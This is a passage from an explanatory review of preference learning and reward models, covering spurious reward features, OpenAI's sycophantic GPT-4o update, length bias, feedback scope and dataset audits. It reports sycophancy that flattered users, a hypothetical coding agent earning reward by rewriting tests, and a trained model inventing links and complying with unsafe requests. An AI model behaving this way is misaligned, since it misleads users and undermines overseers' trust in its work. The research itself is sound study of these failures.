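If the existing comparisons don't separate the possible explanations, a learner could select new ones that do. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested this idea in small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. When the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, the water becomes calm, so the learner may learn to reward calm water. The agent can then earn its reward by standing still anywhere.

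IMPEC keeps a ranked list of the trajectories people have compared. To pick the next trajectory, it estimates how much knowing that trajectory's place in the ranking would reduce the reward model's uncertainty. If one version of the model gives high reward for calm water and another for reaching the goal, a trajectory that stops halfway is informative because the two versions would rank it differently. Once people have placed a trajectory in the list, the method can infer how it compares with all the others, so a few questions yield many preferences.

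With the same number of questions, IMPEC earned a higher average reward than the standard method in all six tasks. When the agent had to cross a strip of lava, IMPEC averaged 17.7 and the standard method 8.7. All the methods did badly when the agent had to find a particular door. Each result comes from only five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also kept the simulated preferences fairly free of noise, and IMPEC may not handle noisy preferences well.

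The most important finding was how many of the five runs ended up rewarding the spurious goal. With the standard method, the same task could produce a reward for reaching the goal in one run and a reward for calm water in another, as expected when the evidence fits both.

### Hearts for saying goodbye

Companies that train chatbots on their users' reactions have less control over which comparisons they get. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message in Meta's AI chatbot. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, and the team treated hearts as a practical sign of satisfaction.

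About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages, 10% of them with hearts, to predict the chance that a user would give one. To check it, they had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried that version.

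The result is impressive, but the team had not trained any of those ten versions directly to earn hearts. They next trained three versions of a large Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 and changing only the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in live rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
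| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. A pleasant conversation probably leads to both a friendly farewell and a heart, but the reward model learned to score farewells highly. When this reward was weighted most heavily, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye several times in a row, mainly when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

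The rate of hearts rose in live use, so the reward model had predicted hearts correctly. The mistake was to treat a heart as a judgement of the message it was attached to, when it may have been thanks for the whole conversation. Counting hearts can't detect this, and the team found the problem by reading what the chatbot wrote.

Some of the changes were reasonable. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where many users may want warmth. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, even though people also gave hearts to answers they thought were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

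They had checked in advance that the reward model's scores had little correlation with one spurious feature, length, and the chatbot's messages barely changed in length during training. No similar check caught the goodbyes beforehand.

Hearts are hard to interpret partly because each one applies to a single message. When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the user's mood and everything said earlier are the same for both, so they can't explain the choice. But they could explain a heart on a single message. To measure how much accuracy is lost without pairs, Han and colleagues took an existing set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between answers than one trained on the pairs.

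That is encouraging for learning from single ratings in general, but it is weaker evidence about hearts. The labels still came from people who had compared two answers, and none of them were accepting an answer because they had to log off.

### Thumbs-up and the flattering chatbot

A more widely noticed failure happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

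In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

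OpenAI describes the thumbs data as one of several contributing causes. It called this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. Its account is good evidence about what changed and when, but the size of each change's effect remains unknown.

Before release, a small group of users tried the new model, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. But if people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will do well both on a reward based on thumbs and on a test that counts them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy then, and it released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

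Better attribution would not necessarily have prevented the episode. In the robot experiments, the learned reward differed from what the preferences were based on. Here, some users may have sincerely liked being agreed with, and a learner that identified agreement as the reason for their thumbs-up would have been right. It would then need to know whether they would still approve after acting on the advice, which is the question that Liang and colleagues tried to answer by showing people the consequences of their shopping decisions. (Praise for a chatbot that ignores its safety rules raises a similar difficulty.)

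### Length, layout and other matters of style

A reward model can readily learn to reward length and style because both are easy to detect and appear in every answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures five such features: the number of characters, paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the amount of word overlap.

A longer answer may contain more useful information, so researchers can't assume that every preference for longer answers is a mistake. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore uses school mathematics questions, whose correct answers can be lengthened or shortened without becoming wrong. Its standard is that wordiness alone shouldn't make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer. It also cites earlier work in which attempts to remove length bias overcorrected and made models perform worse.

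Cases where people chose the plainer answer are especially informative. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects them from a large set of real votes on pairs of chatbot answers. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one. These are separating pairs like those in the correct-and-warm example, but they come from existing data instead of being written for the purpose.

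*SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test that sets style against quality. In the earlier table, weights of (1, 1) gave the same result because the credit for style cancelled the credit for substance.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a weak effect by itself. It found a preference for longer and more positive answers that was too slight to explain the model's decisions, but it warns that the features can add up to a larger bias.

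Repeated training can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) followed a language model through several rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote new pairs of answers, a judge picked the better answer in each pair, and the model learned from those choices.

| Stage of training | Average length in characters | Wins against GPT-4, adjusted for length |
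|---|---|---|
| Before learning from preferences | 901 | 7.6% |
| After learning from an initial set of preferences | 1,409 | 9.9% |
| After four more rounds, with a separate reward model as judge | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| After four more rounds, with the model judging its own answers | 2,412 | 14.2% |
| After four more rounds with Kim and colleagues' method | 1,187 | 15.2% |

The win rate rose even after adjusting for length, so the longer answers weren't simply worse. But the last row shows the model could improve as much without growing so wordy. In that version, GPT-4o first guessed the reason for each choice in the initial data, such as clarity, tone or depth. Later rounds kept the mix of reasons roughly constant so that no single reason could dominate. With both of the other repeated methods, the model also became worse at recognising harmless and honest answers.

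Penalising length directly did little in this experiment, reducing the average from 1,709 characters to 1,689. A stronger penalty can shorten answers and cause a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for every token:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

With λ set to 0, training didn't change the model's accuracy or expressed confidence. With λ at 4 or 8, its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The researchers argue that this happens because spurious features are correlated with one another, so a policy that can no longer earn reward through length learns to earn it through confidence. They ran each setting four times, with one model and one reward model,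 so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward designed to encourage a playful, "nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same problems without them. The nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 67% of the mentions of goblins.

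The goblin reward came from OpenAI's attempt to encourage a playful style rather than from users' praise, but the error was of the same kind. Some playful answers contained goblins, and the reward reinforced the goblins as well as the playfulness. The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to answers outside the playful personality.

### What raters read before they choose

A reward model processes every word of both answers, but the person who chose between them may not have read them all. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what people looked at while they compared answers. They blurred the text, so participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three hundred people judged ten pairs each, giving three judgements for each of the 1,000 pairs.

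People often decided before reaching the end of an answer. They rarely skipped words near the beginning but skipped more as the answer went on. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. The researchers suspect that people recognise a poor answer early and stop reading it carefully.

In 54% of the trials, people reread something. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. This looks more like confirming a decision than reconsidering the other answer.

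A rater's choice can't have been based on words they skipped. For example, a rater might prefer an answer after reading only its clear first half, and miss a wrong figure at the end. The reward model is still trained on the whole answer as the preferred one, including the figure. Such errors should average out over many comparisons if endings vary independently of beginnings. They won't if the model that writes the answers tends to pair certain openings with certain errors, for instance by following a confident opening with a made-up source.

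The recordings don't show that skipping led to bad judgements. Pairs of raters who agreed had read about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed. Agreement was modest overall, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was higher when raters had reread something, and lower when they had gone back and forth between the two answers. Reading with a mouse is also slower and less natural than ordinary reading, which may have encouraged raters to skip.

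Records of what raters read avoid one problem with asking them for their reasons, which is that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, as Wu found. The records can't show why someone preferred an answer, but they can rule out some explanations. De Langis and colleagues suggest that future reward models could use these records to give less weight to words that raters skipped. They also suggest asking raters questions about the later part of each answer to give them a reason to read it.

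## Deciding how widely a piece of feedback should apply

In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. It is clear which answer the user wants changed and how, but a system that learns from the correction can still apply it too widely or too narrowly.

| Limit on scope | Too wide | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Leaves cheese off the shopping list for the user's office party | Makes the pasta vegan, then suggests chicken as the next course |
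| Person | Gives vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta | Fixes a wrong cooking time only for the user who reported it |
| Time | Keeps suggesting vegan meals after the vegan guest has gone home | Goes back to cheese the next evening |

Users seldom say how widely their feedback should apply. *Feedback by Design* (2026), which examined how people correct chatbots, reports that everyday feedback rarely goes beyond local corrections to the task at hand.

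### Which complaints hold for everyone

To choose real complaints for their experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed praise, then had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each remaining piece of feedback contained something useful that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It accepted 47.9% of the pieces. A human reviewer checked 165 verdicts and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect. The reviewer didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

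The reviewer could see the model's reasoning, which may have encouraged agreement. The rejected half isn't all personal taste, because a complaint with nothing to act on would fail the same test.

A learner that pools feedback from everyone can be misled by who chooses to complain. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a pasta recipe and 50 of them are vegan. If those 50 object to the cheese and the other 950 say nothing, all the feedback about cheese is negative. The learner will learn that people don't want cheese on pasta, and more feedback collected the same way will reinforce the error.

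People can also disagree about how a preference should change with the situation. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), 12 participants taught a robot how far to stay from a person, depending on how sharp a utensil it was holding. Six had broadly the same preference, and the other six described five variations.

### Teaching a model where a remark applies

An early method dealt with the kind of task. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, started from a single sentence of feedback, such as a request to answer specific Python coding questions with only code. Their method, C3PO, turns that sentence into training data:

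1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the remark might matter, then writes prompts in each category that the remark covers, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
2. It also writes near misses, which look related but fall outside the remark's scope. One asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
3. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing collection, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
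4. The model answers every prompt without seeing the remark. For the prompts in scope, it then revises its answer to follow the remark.
5. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers in scope and to keep giving its original answers everywhere else.

The training loss has one term for each group of prompts:

loss = L_pref(in scope) + λ₁ · L_keep(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_keep(near misses)

L_keep is −log π(y₀ | x), which is small when the model is still likely to give its original answer y₀. L_pref comes from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a way of training a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model:

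L_pref = −log σ( log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here y⁺ is the revised answer, y⁻ is the original, π₀ is the model before training, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula for turning a gap into a probability. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the revised answer and less likely to give the original.

Stephan and colleagues show that these pairs imply a reward, which is the log of how many times more likely an answer is when the model revises using the remark than when it answers normally. That reward isn't limited to Python questions, so the method relies on the two L_keep terms to stop the remark from being applied outside its scope.

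One study tested 100 remarks on a model with 7 billion parameters. Adherence runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the trained model follows the remark where it applies. Overgeneralization is the average size of the change where the remark doesn't apply, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Adherence in scope | Overgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Put the remark in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
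| Train on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus original answers out of scope | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The first method told the model to apply the remark only where it was relevant, but the model still overgeneralized badly. C3PO reduced that error by about 70%, but also reduced adherence to the remark where it was relevant by about 17%. Adherence also depended on how strictly training preserved the model's other behaviour. When the researchers made the model match its old probabilities for every possible next word, instead of just its old answers, it followed the remark much less well where it was relevant.

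GPT-4 decided where each remark applied, and the test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts. If GPT-4 got a remark's scope wrong, the model would learn the mistake and the test would count it as correct.

### Separating requirements from optional extras

C3PO needs someone to state a rule, but chat users usually just react to an answer. SLIFT, from *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), starts from those reactions. It breaks a user's message into separate points and compares each with the original request.

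- A *Fix* is something every fully satisfactory answer to the request would have, such as a correct fact.
- A *Spec* is a compatible extra that a satisfactory answer could do without, such as an analogy from the kitchen.
- A *Null* gives no reliable direction for improving the answer. An unrelated request for a poem is one example.

By this test, "make it vegan" is a Spec, because a recipe with cheese is a good answer to someone who only asked for pasta.

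Two models each sorted the points from real conversations, classing 18–19% as Fixes, 43–44% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. These shares aren't comparable with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 47.9%, because that figure counts whole pieces of feedback after removing praise. But both results suggest that a learner shouldn't turn every complaint into a new default.

SLIFT trains one add-on on the Fixes to change the model's default behaviour, and a second on the Specs. The second add-on reads the request and the finished answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. Li and colleagues tested what happens without this separation, using a 14-billion-parameter model trained on real conversations.

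| Version | Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9% | 63.8% |
| Full method | 69.7% | 66.4% |
| Specs also change the default | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Specs discarded | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| Second add-on never trained to leave an answer alone | 57.6% | 64.1% |

Separating the two kinds of feedback helped by about two points. In the last row, a model that was trained to make extra changes, but never to hold back, followed instructions worse than before. The full method changed only 13% of the answers on that test.

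SLIFT limits an extra to a kind of task but not to a person. Its second add-on learns from everyone's conversations and has no information about who is asking, so one user's wish for vegan pasta could lead it to suggest the same change to someone else.

### Crediting the memories behind a reply

Many assistants store a user's preferences as text and add them to the model's input in later conversations. When the user reacts to a reply that drew on several of these preferences, the system has to decide which of them deserve credit or blame.

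Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, describe a system called VARS that learns which memories to use from the user's next message:

1. A small model extracts preferences as conditions and actions, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". It finds 97.5% of the preferences in its test data, but only 37.7% of what it extracts is correct.
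2. A keyword rule sets the scope. A preference is global if its condition contains a term such as "always" or "any task", or has fewer than three words and no specialist terms. Up to ten global preferences go into every prompt.
3. For the rest, VARS ranks memories by their relevance to the request plus a bonus based on what has worked for this user.
4. It scores the user's next message. Words like "incorrect" and "redo" count as −1, and words like "thanks" and "continue" count for up to +1. If the topic has changed, VARS shrinks the score.
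5. It then updates the bonus, so that memories similar to the ones it used rank higher after a good score and lower after a bad one.

The rule in step 2 can easily set the wrong scope. The condition "at work" is only two words long, so a preference with that condition could end up in every prompt, including personal ones.

The bonus depends on two lists of numbers for each user, one that lasts across conversations and one that starts again at zero each time. This gives VARS a rough way to separate lasting preferences from passing ones. Both lists receive updates in proportion to:

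g · (r − b) · (average of the memories used − average expected)

Here *r* is the score, *b* is the user's usual score, and *g* is the share of the reaction that VARS attributes to its choice of memories.

| Next message | Memories used | g |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | None similar to the request | 0.9 |
| Strongly negative | At least one relevant to the request | 0.2 |
| Positive | At least one relevant to the request | 0.6 |
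| Anything else | | 0.3 |

The reasoning is that if VARS had a relevant memory and the user still complained, the model probably wrote a poor answer. That is often sensible, but credit can reach the wrong memory in two ways.

Averaging can give credit to a preference the user wasn't praising. Suppose a reply uses two memories, "show each step" and "use Python", and the user writes "thanks" because the steps were clear. Both memories contribute to the average, so the preference for Python gains credit too. The blue circle gained value from "good job" in the same way.

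The other comes from the table. Say the user wants pasta for a friend who loves cheese, VARS applies the vegan preference, and the user writes "redo this". The memory came from a request for pasta, so it looks highly relevant, and *g* is only 0.2. With *b* at zero, the complaint counts for −0.2, while an earlier "thanks" for a vegan dinner counted for +0.6. It would take three such complaints to cancel that one "thanks", even though the memory caused the problem.

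Hao and colleagues tested VARS with 60 simulated users from *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), a benchmark whose users insist on their preferences over many sessions. VARS completed 55.2% of the tasks, compared with 52.0% for the same system without the learned bonus and 54.3% for an assistant with no memory. VARS ran out of turns in 26.4% of sessions, compared with 44.3% for the version without the bonus.

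The evidence that credit reached the right memories is weaker. If credit had reached them, users with similar preferences should have ended up with similar lists of numbers, but the correlation between preference similarity and list similarity was only 0.04 and not statistically significant. However, the quarter of user pairs with the most similar preferences did end up with more similar lists than the quarter with the least similar preferences.

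### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

A model can know a user's preference and still apply it in the wrong place. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models a memory containing preferences such as a taste for jokes and emojis, then asked for formal messages to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. One model titled a loan application "Turning a Plot Twist into a Comeback". GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. Both applied about 88% of the preferences that did belong.

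Telling the models to use only suitable preferences greatly reduced misuse. Gemini 3 Pro's misuse rate fell from 86% to 13%, while its rate of appropriate use fell by only 4 points. GPT-5.2's misuse rate fell to 22%.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight newer models on cases less obvious than leaving jokes out of a formal letter. Each of its 1,227 pairs places the same preference and request in two situations, and the preference suits only one of them. The models wrote an answer for each situation. They used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs and handled both correctly in only 4–18%.

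In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. When the user has only enough credit left for coffee from the self-serve urn, Claude Opus 5 advises skipping it and getting coffee somewhere else later. Some coffee lovers would agree, so the benchmark's scoring of this case is debatable. But two people who independently judged 200 pairs from a revised version of the data agreed 99% of the time on where the preference applied, so most cases are probably clearer.

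Lu and colleagues excluded answers that offered an option for each situation without choosing one, although a user might find such an answer helpful. Most models did much better when they chose from four ready-made replies instead of writing their own, and seven of the eight handled 54–66% of pairs correctly. A stricter instruction helped less than it had with formal letters: GPT-6 Astra still used the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs, down from 71%.

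Checking whether a memory is relevant to the request doesn't solve the problem. In 99.4% of pairs, a classifier that saw only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in both situations. This is unsurprising because the preference and the request are the same in both.

Systems also retrieve memories that have nothing to do with the request. For *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when it had no memory, and between 38 and 78 with four memory systems. Filtering or compressing the memories helped somewhat, but often made the assistants worse at using personal information when they should.

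### Preferences that change, and feedback the user has to repeat

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both which tasks feedback should apply to and for how long. Four simulated users relied on the same assistant at work and in their personal lives for 99 sessions over four simulated months. They revealed their preferences, such as how often it should contact them unprompted, only through their reactions. Five of each user's preferences changed during the study, each after an action by the assistant had an unwelcome result.

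The most successful memory system was a file of notes that the assistant read in full each time. The table shows how often the assistant picked the right behaviour, averaged over four models.

| | No memory | File of notes | Told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any preference | 49.6% | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| Right both at work and at home, where the two differ | 21.8% | 14.4% | 99.5% |
| Right both before and after a change | 11.2% | 25.4% | 98.3% |

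The notes helped the assistant keep up with changes, but didn't help it tell work from home. When a user's preferences differed between the two, it applied the preference from one to the other in 27% of cases. One user asked it, in a personal session, to deal with one task at a time. The assistant filed this under a general heading and then also took tasks one at a time at work, where the user wanted it to organise several topics together. The comparison between work and home uses only 18 pairs of preferences, so the drop from 21.8% to 14.4% may be partly due to chance.

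The other three memory systems made the opposite error. They stored past conversations or extracts from them and searched for relevant pieces, but did no better than having no memory. In two cases that Li and colleagues traced in detail, the system had stored the user's preference, but its search didn't find it. In one of these, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. The system retrieved the reminder without the objection, and the assistant chose to keep contacting the user often, which leaves the user to make the same complaint again.

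Coding agents have this problem too. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections that one developer had made over about two months and tested whether agents followed them in later tasks, averaging the results over six models.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 31.6% |
| Memories found by search | 42.5% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
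| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with their scope and a way to check them | 70.1% |

Selecting the relevant rules made almost no difference here. The agents often acknowledged a rule or repeated it in their plans, then failed to follow it. Results improved much more when the system also specified where each rule applied and checked the agents' work against it.

TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built from this finding, determines how widely a correction should apply before storing it. It discards instructions meant for a single task, records whether a rule covers all projects or only one, and leaves a rule inactive if its scope is unclear. Later feedback can revise a rule, but TellOnce removes one only when the user explicitly withdraws it. A developer who asks for detailed comments during one difficult week and never mentions them again may therefore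 keep getting them.

In tests with simulated users, TellOnce had the fewest violations in all six combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Luna on one set of tasks, the agent violated a preference in 35% of rounds, compared with 74% for the best competing system. That measure counts failures to follow a preference that applied, so it rewards a system for remembering more. It doesn't directly penalise applying rules where they don't belong, so an agent that followed every rule everywhere could do well on it.

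## Testing a learned reward and correcting a wrong attribution

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of its training data. A high score shows that the model can predict people's choices, but a model can do this using features that didn't influence those choices, because the held-out comparisons contain the same coincidences as the training data.

Suppose a developer holds out 1,000 comparisons of coding sessions. In 980, one session repaired the code and passed the tests, the other failed them, and the reviewer preferred the one that passed. In the other 20, one session passed by rewriting a test, and the reviewer noticed and preferred an honest attempt that failed. A reward model that scores only whether the tests pass gets 980 comparisons right, so it is 98% accurate. But a policy trained against it can get the maximum reward by rewriting tests, so behavior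 that appeared in 2% of the comparisons may become most of what the policy does. Tien and colleagues' robots failed in much the same way, with reward models that were more than 90% accurate.

### Four further tests

1. Write pairs of answers that differ in one property and compare their scores. One session could repair the tax function and the other rewrite the test, with the same result and the same final report. The repair should score clearly higher. If only the warmth of the report differs, the scores should be about equal.
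2. Shift or shuffle the feedback and train again. If the policy improves as much as before, the improvement didn't come from matching feedback to what it was about.
3. Train a policy against the reward model and have people judge its behaviour at several stages. The warning sign is a learned reward that keeps rising while people's judgements level off or fall.
4. Find the concepts that separate preferred answers from rejected ones, and ask whether anyone meant to reward them.

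Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, applied the idea behind the first test to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained small language models with a known reward, the sum of the sentiment ratings of a text's words. They compared the activations for sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and trained a simple model to predict the reward from the differences. The simple model's errors indicated where the language model had learned something other than the true reward. Any one set of sentences may differ in unintended ways, but only the intended contrast should be consistent across a large and varied collection.

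Developers can use shuffling to test whether a reward model has learned a specific spurious feature, such as length. They group comparisons by how much longer one answer is, then shuffle the verdicts ("longer preferred" or "shorter preferred") within each group. Longer answers still win as often as before, but the verdicts no longer depend on anything else in the answers. If training on the shuffled verdicts produces much the same policy, the original reward model had learned little besides length.

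Failing a shuffle test is more informative than passing one, because a wrong reward can also pass. FACA's gains vanished when Zhao and colleagues moved each reaction by one segment, which showed that the match between reactions and segments mattered. Shuffling the hearts in Meta's chatbot data would also have made the gains vanish, even though the reward was wrong, because shuffling would have broken the link between hearts and goodbyes along with any link between hearts and good answers.

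For the third test, the judges need better information than the people who supplied the feedback. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o relied on the same kind of approval that had helped train it. An easier preliminary version of the test is to have the existing model write many answers to each prompt, then to read the ones the reward model scores highest.

### Turning activations into concepts

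The first two tests work best when the developer already suspects that the model has learned a particular concept. To find candidates, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) searched a preference dataset for concepts that a model would probably learn from it.

Individual activations rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, because a language model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary:

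z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

Here x is the list of activations and z gives the strength of each dictionary entry, or *feature*. TopK keeps the strongest few and sets the rest to zero. The second line rebuilds the activations as x̂, and training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to become fairly specific. One feature might respond to calculations and program code, and another to apologies. A second language model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a label for it.

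Bhalla and colleagues' dictionary had about 65,000 features, with about 128 active at a time. It captured 83% of the variation in the activations on the preference data, so an audit that uses it can miss concepts.

### A statistical test for concepts

They applied the method to Dolci, a public dataset used to train the Olmo language models. It contains about 260,000 pairs of answers, mostly labelled by rules of thumb and AI judges rather than by people. The audit works the same way for either kind of label:

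1. Group features that tend to be active together into concepts. This produced 814 concepts.
2. Group the pairs by subject, using the concepts present in either answer and ignoring which answer won. This produced 512 groups, typically of about 400 pairs.
3. Score each pair on each concept. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the preferred answer's tokens but not the rejected answer's, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score, *u*, is the average over the concept's features.
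4. Compare the average score inside each group with the average outside it.

Step 2 has to group pairs without using which answer was preferred. If it grouped them by how the preferred answer differed from the rejected one, step 4 would only rediscover the differences that defined the groups. Step 4 compares each group with the rest of the data instead of with zero because preferred answers may be longer throughout the data, and many features are more likely to appear in longer answers.

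The comparison uses Welch's test, which allows the two sets to differ in size and spread:

t = (ū_in − ū_out) / √(s²_in / n_in + s²_out / n_out)

Here ū is the average score, s² is the variance of the scores and n is the number of pairs. Suppose the group is 400 pairs about weapons and the concept is refusing a request. The average score is −0.10 inside the group and +0.02 outside, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. The difference is −0.12, its standard error is about 0.015, and t is about −8. That would be strong evidence that refusals to discuss weapons lose more often than other refusals.

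Welch's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but many share a topic or template. Bhalla and colleagues therefore split the data into odd and even rows and kept a result only if it pointed in the same direction in both halves. This check is weak for a search over more than 400,000 combinations (814 concepts and 512 groups), because noise would pass it half the time. They also ranked the results by the smaller of the effects in the two halves, which probably did more to keep chance results from ranking highly.

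A second version of the audit starts from the prompts. It can show whether preferred answers contain more refusals when the request is dangerous, which a developer may want, or when the request is for harmless advice.

### What a model learned from Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci with DPO and measured how the concepts in its answers changed. The main audit's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in those changes. The prompt-based version's predictions accounted for 58%, but they were harder to make because its groups often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures don't show how well the predictions hold for other kinds of request.

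The main audit showed that Dolci often rewards compliance with unsafe requests. After training, the model complied with more of them. It also refused fewer harmless requests, which developers want, so a repair had to undo the added compliance with unsafe requests without bringing back refusals of harmless ones.

The prompt-based version produced odder findings. Training made the model more likely to go along with users' speculative physics theories, write questionable fan fiction, and recognise which benchmark a question came from, which makes benchmark scores harder to trust. The model also added more links to resources on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of those links were invented.

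### Auditing people's own choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, audited seven preference datasets, including several with votes from people. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between two answers' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. Each dataset got just 32 features, with about four active per pair. They then estimated each feature's effect on people's choices:

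P(A preferred) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is their difference in length, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula. The fitted numbers are α, β and γ. Including ℓ stops a feature from getting credit just because it makes answers longer.

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in how often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by chatbot users | Refuses the request | −31 points |
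| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF, choices by annotators | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment, choices by annotators | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the last row, the problem seemed to be that sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. A political preference seems less likely, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could easily learn that people dislike the topic, and then mark down answers about sustainability even when a user wants them.

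The LMArena result about refusals is different because the voters apparently did prefer the unsafe answers, so the reward model trained on their votes had learned their preference correctly. It picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would have scored 25%. The researchers overrode the voters' preference by reversing the 1,000 votes that showed it most clearly, which raised the score to 46.2% without measurable harm to other abilities.

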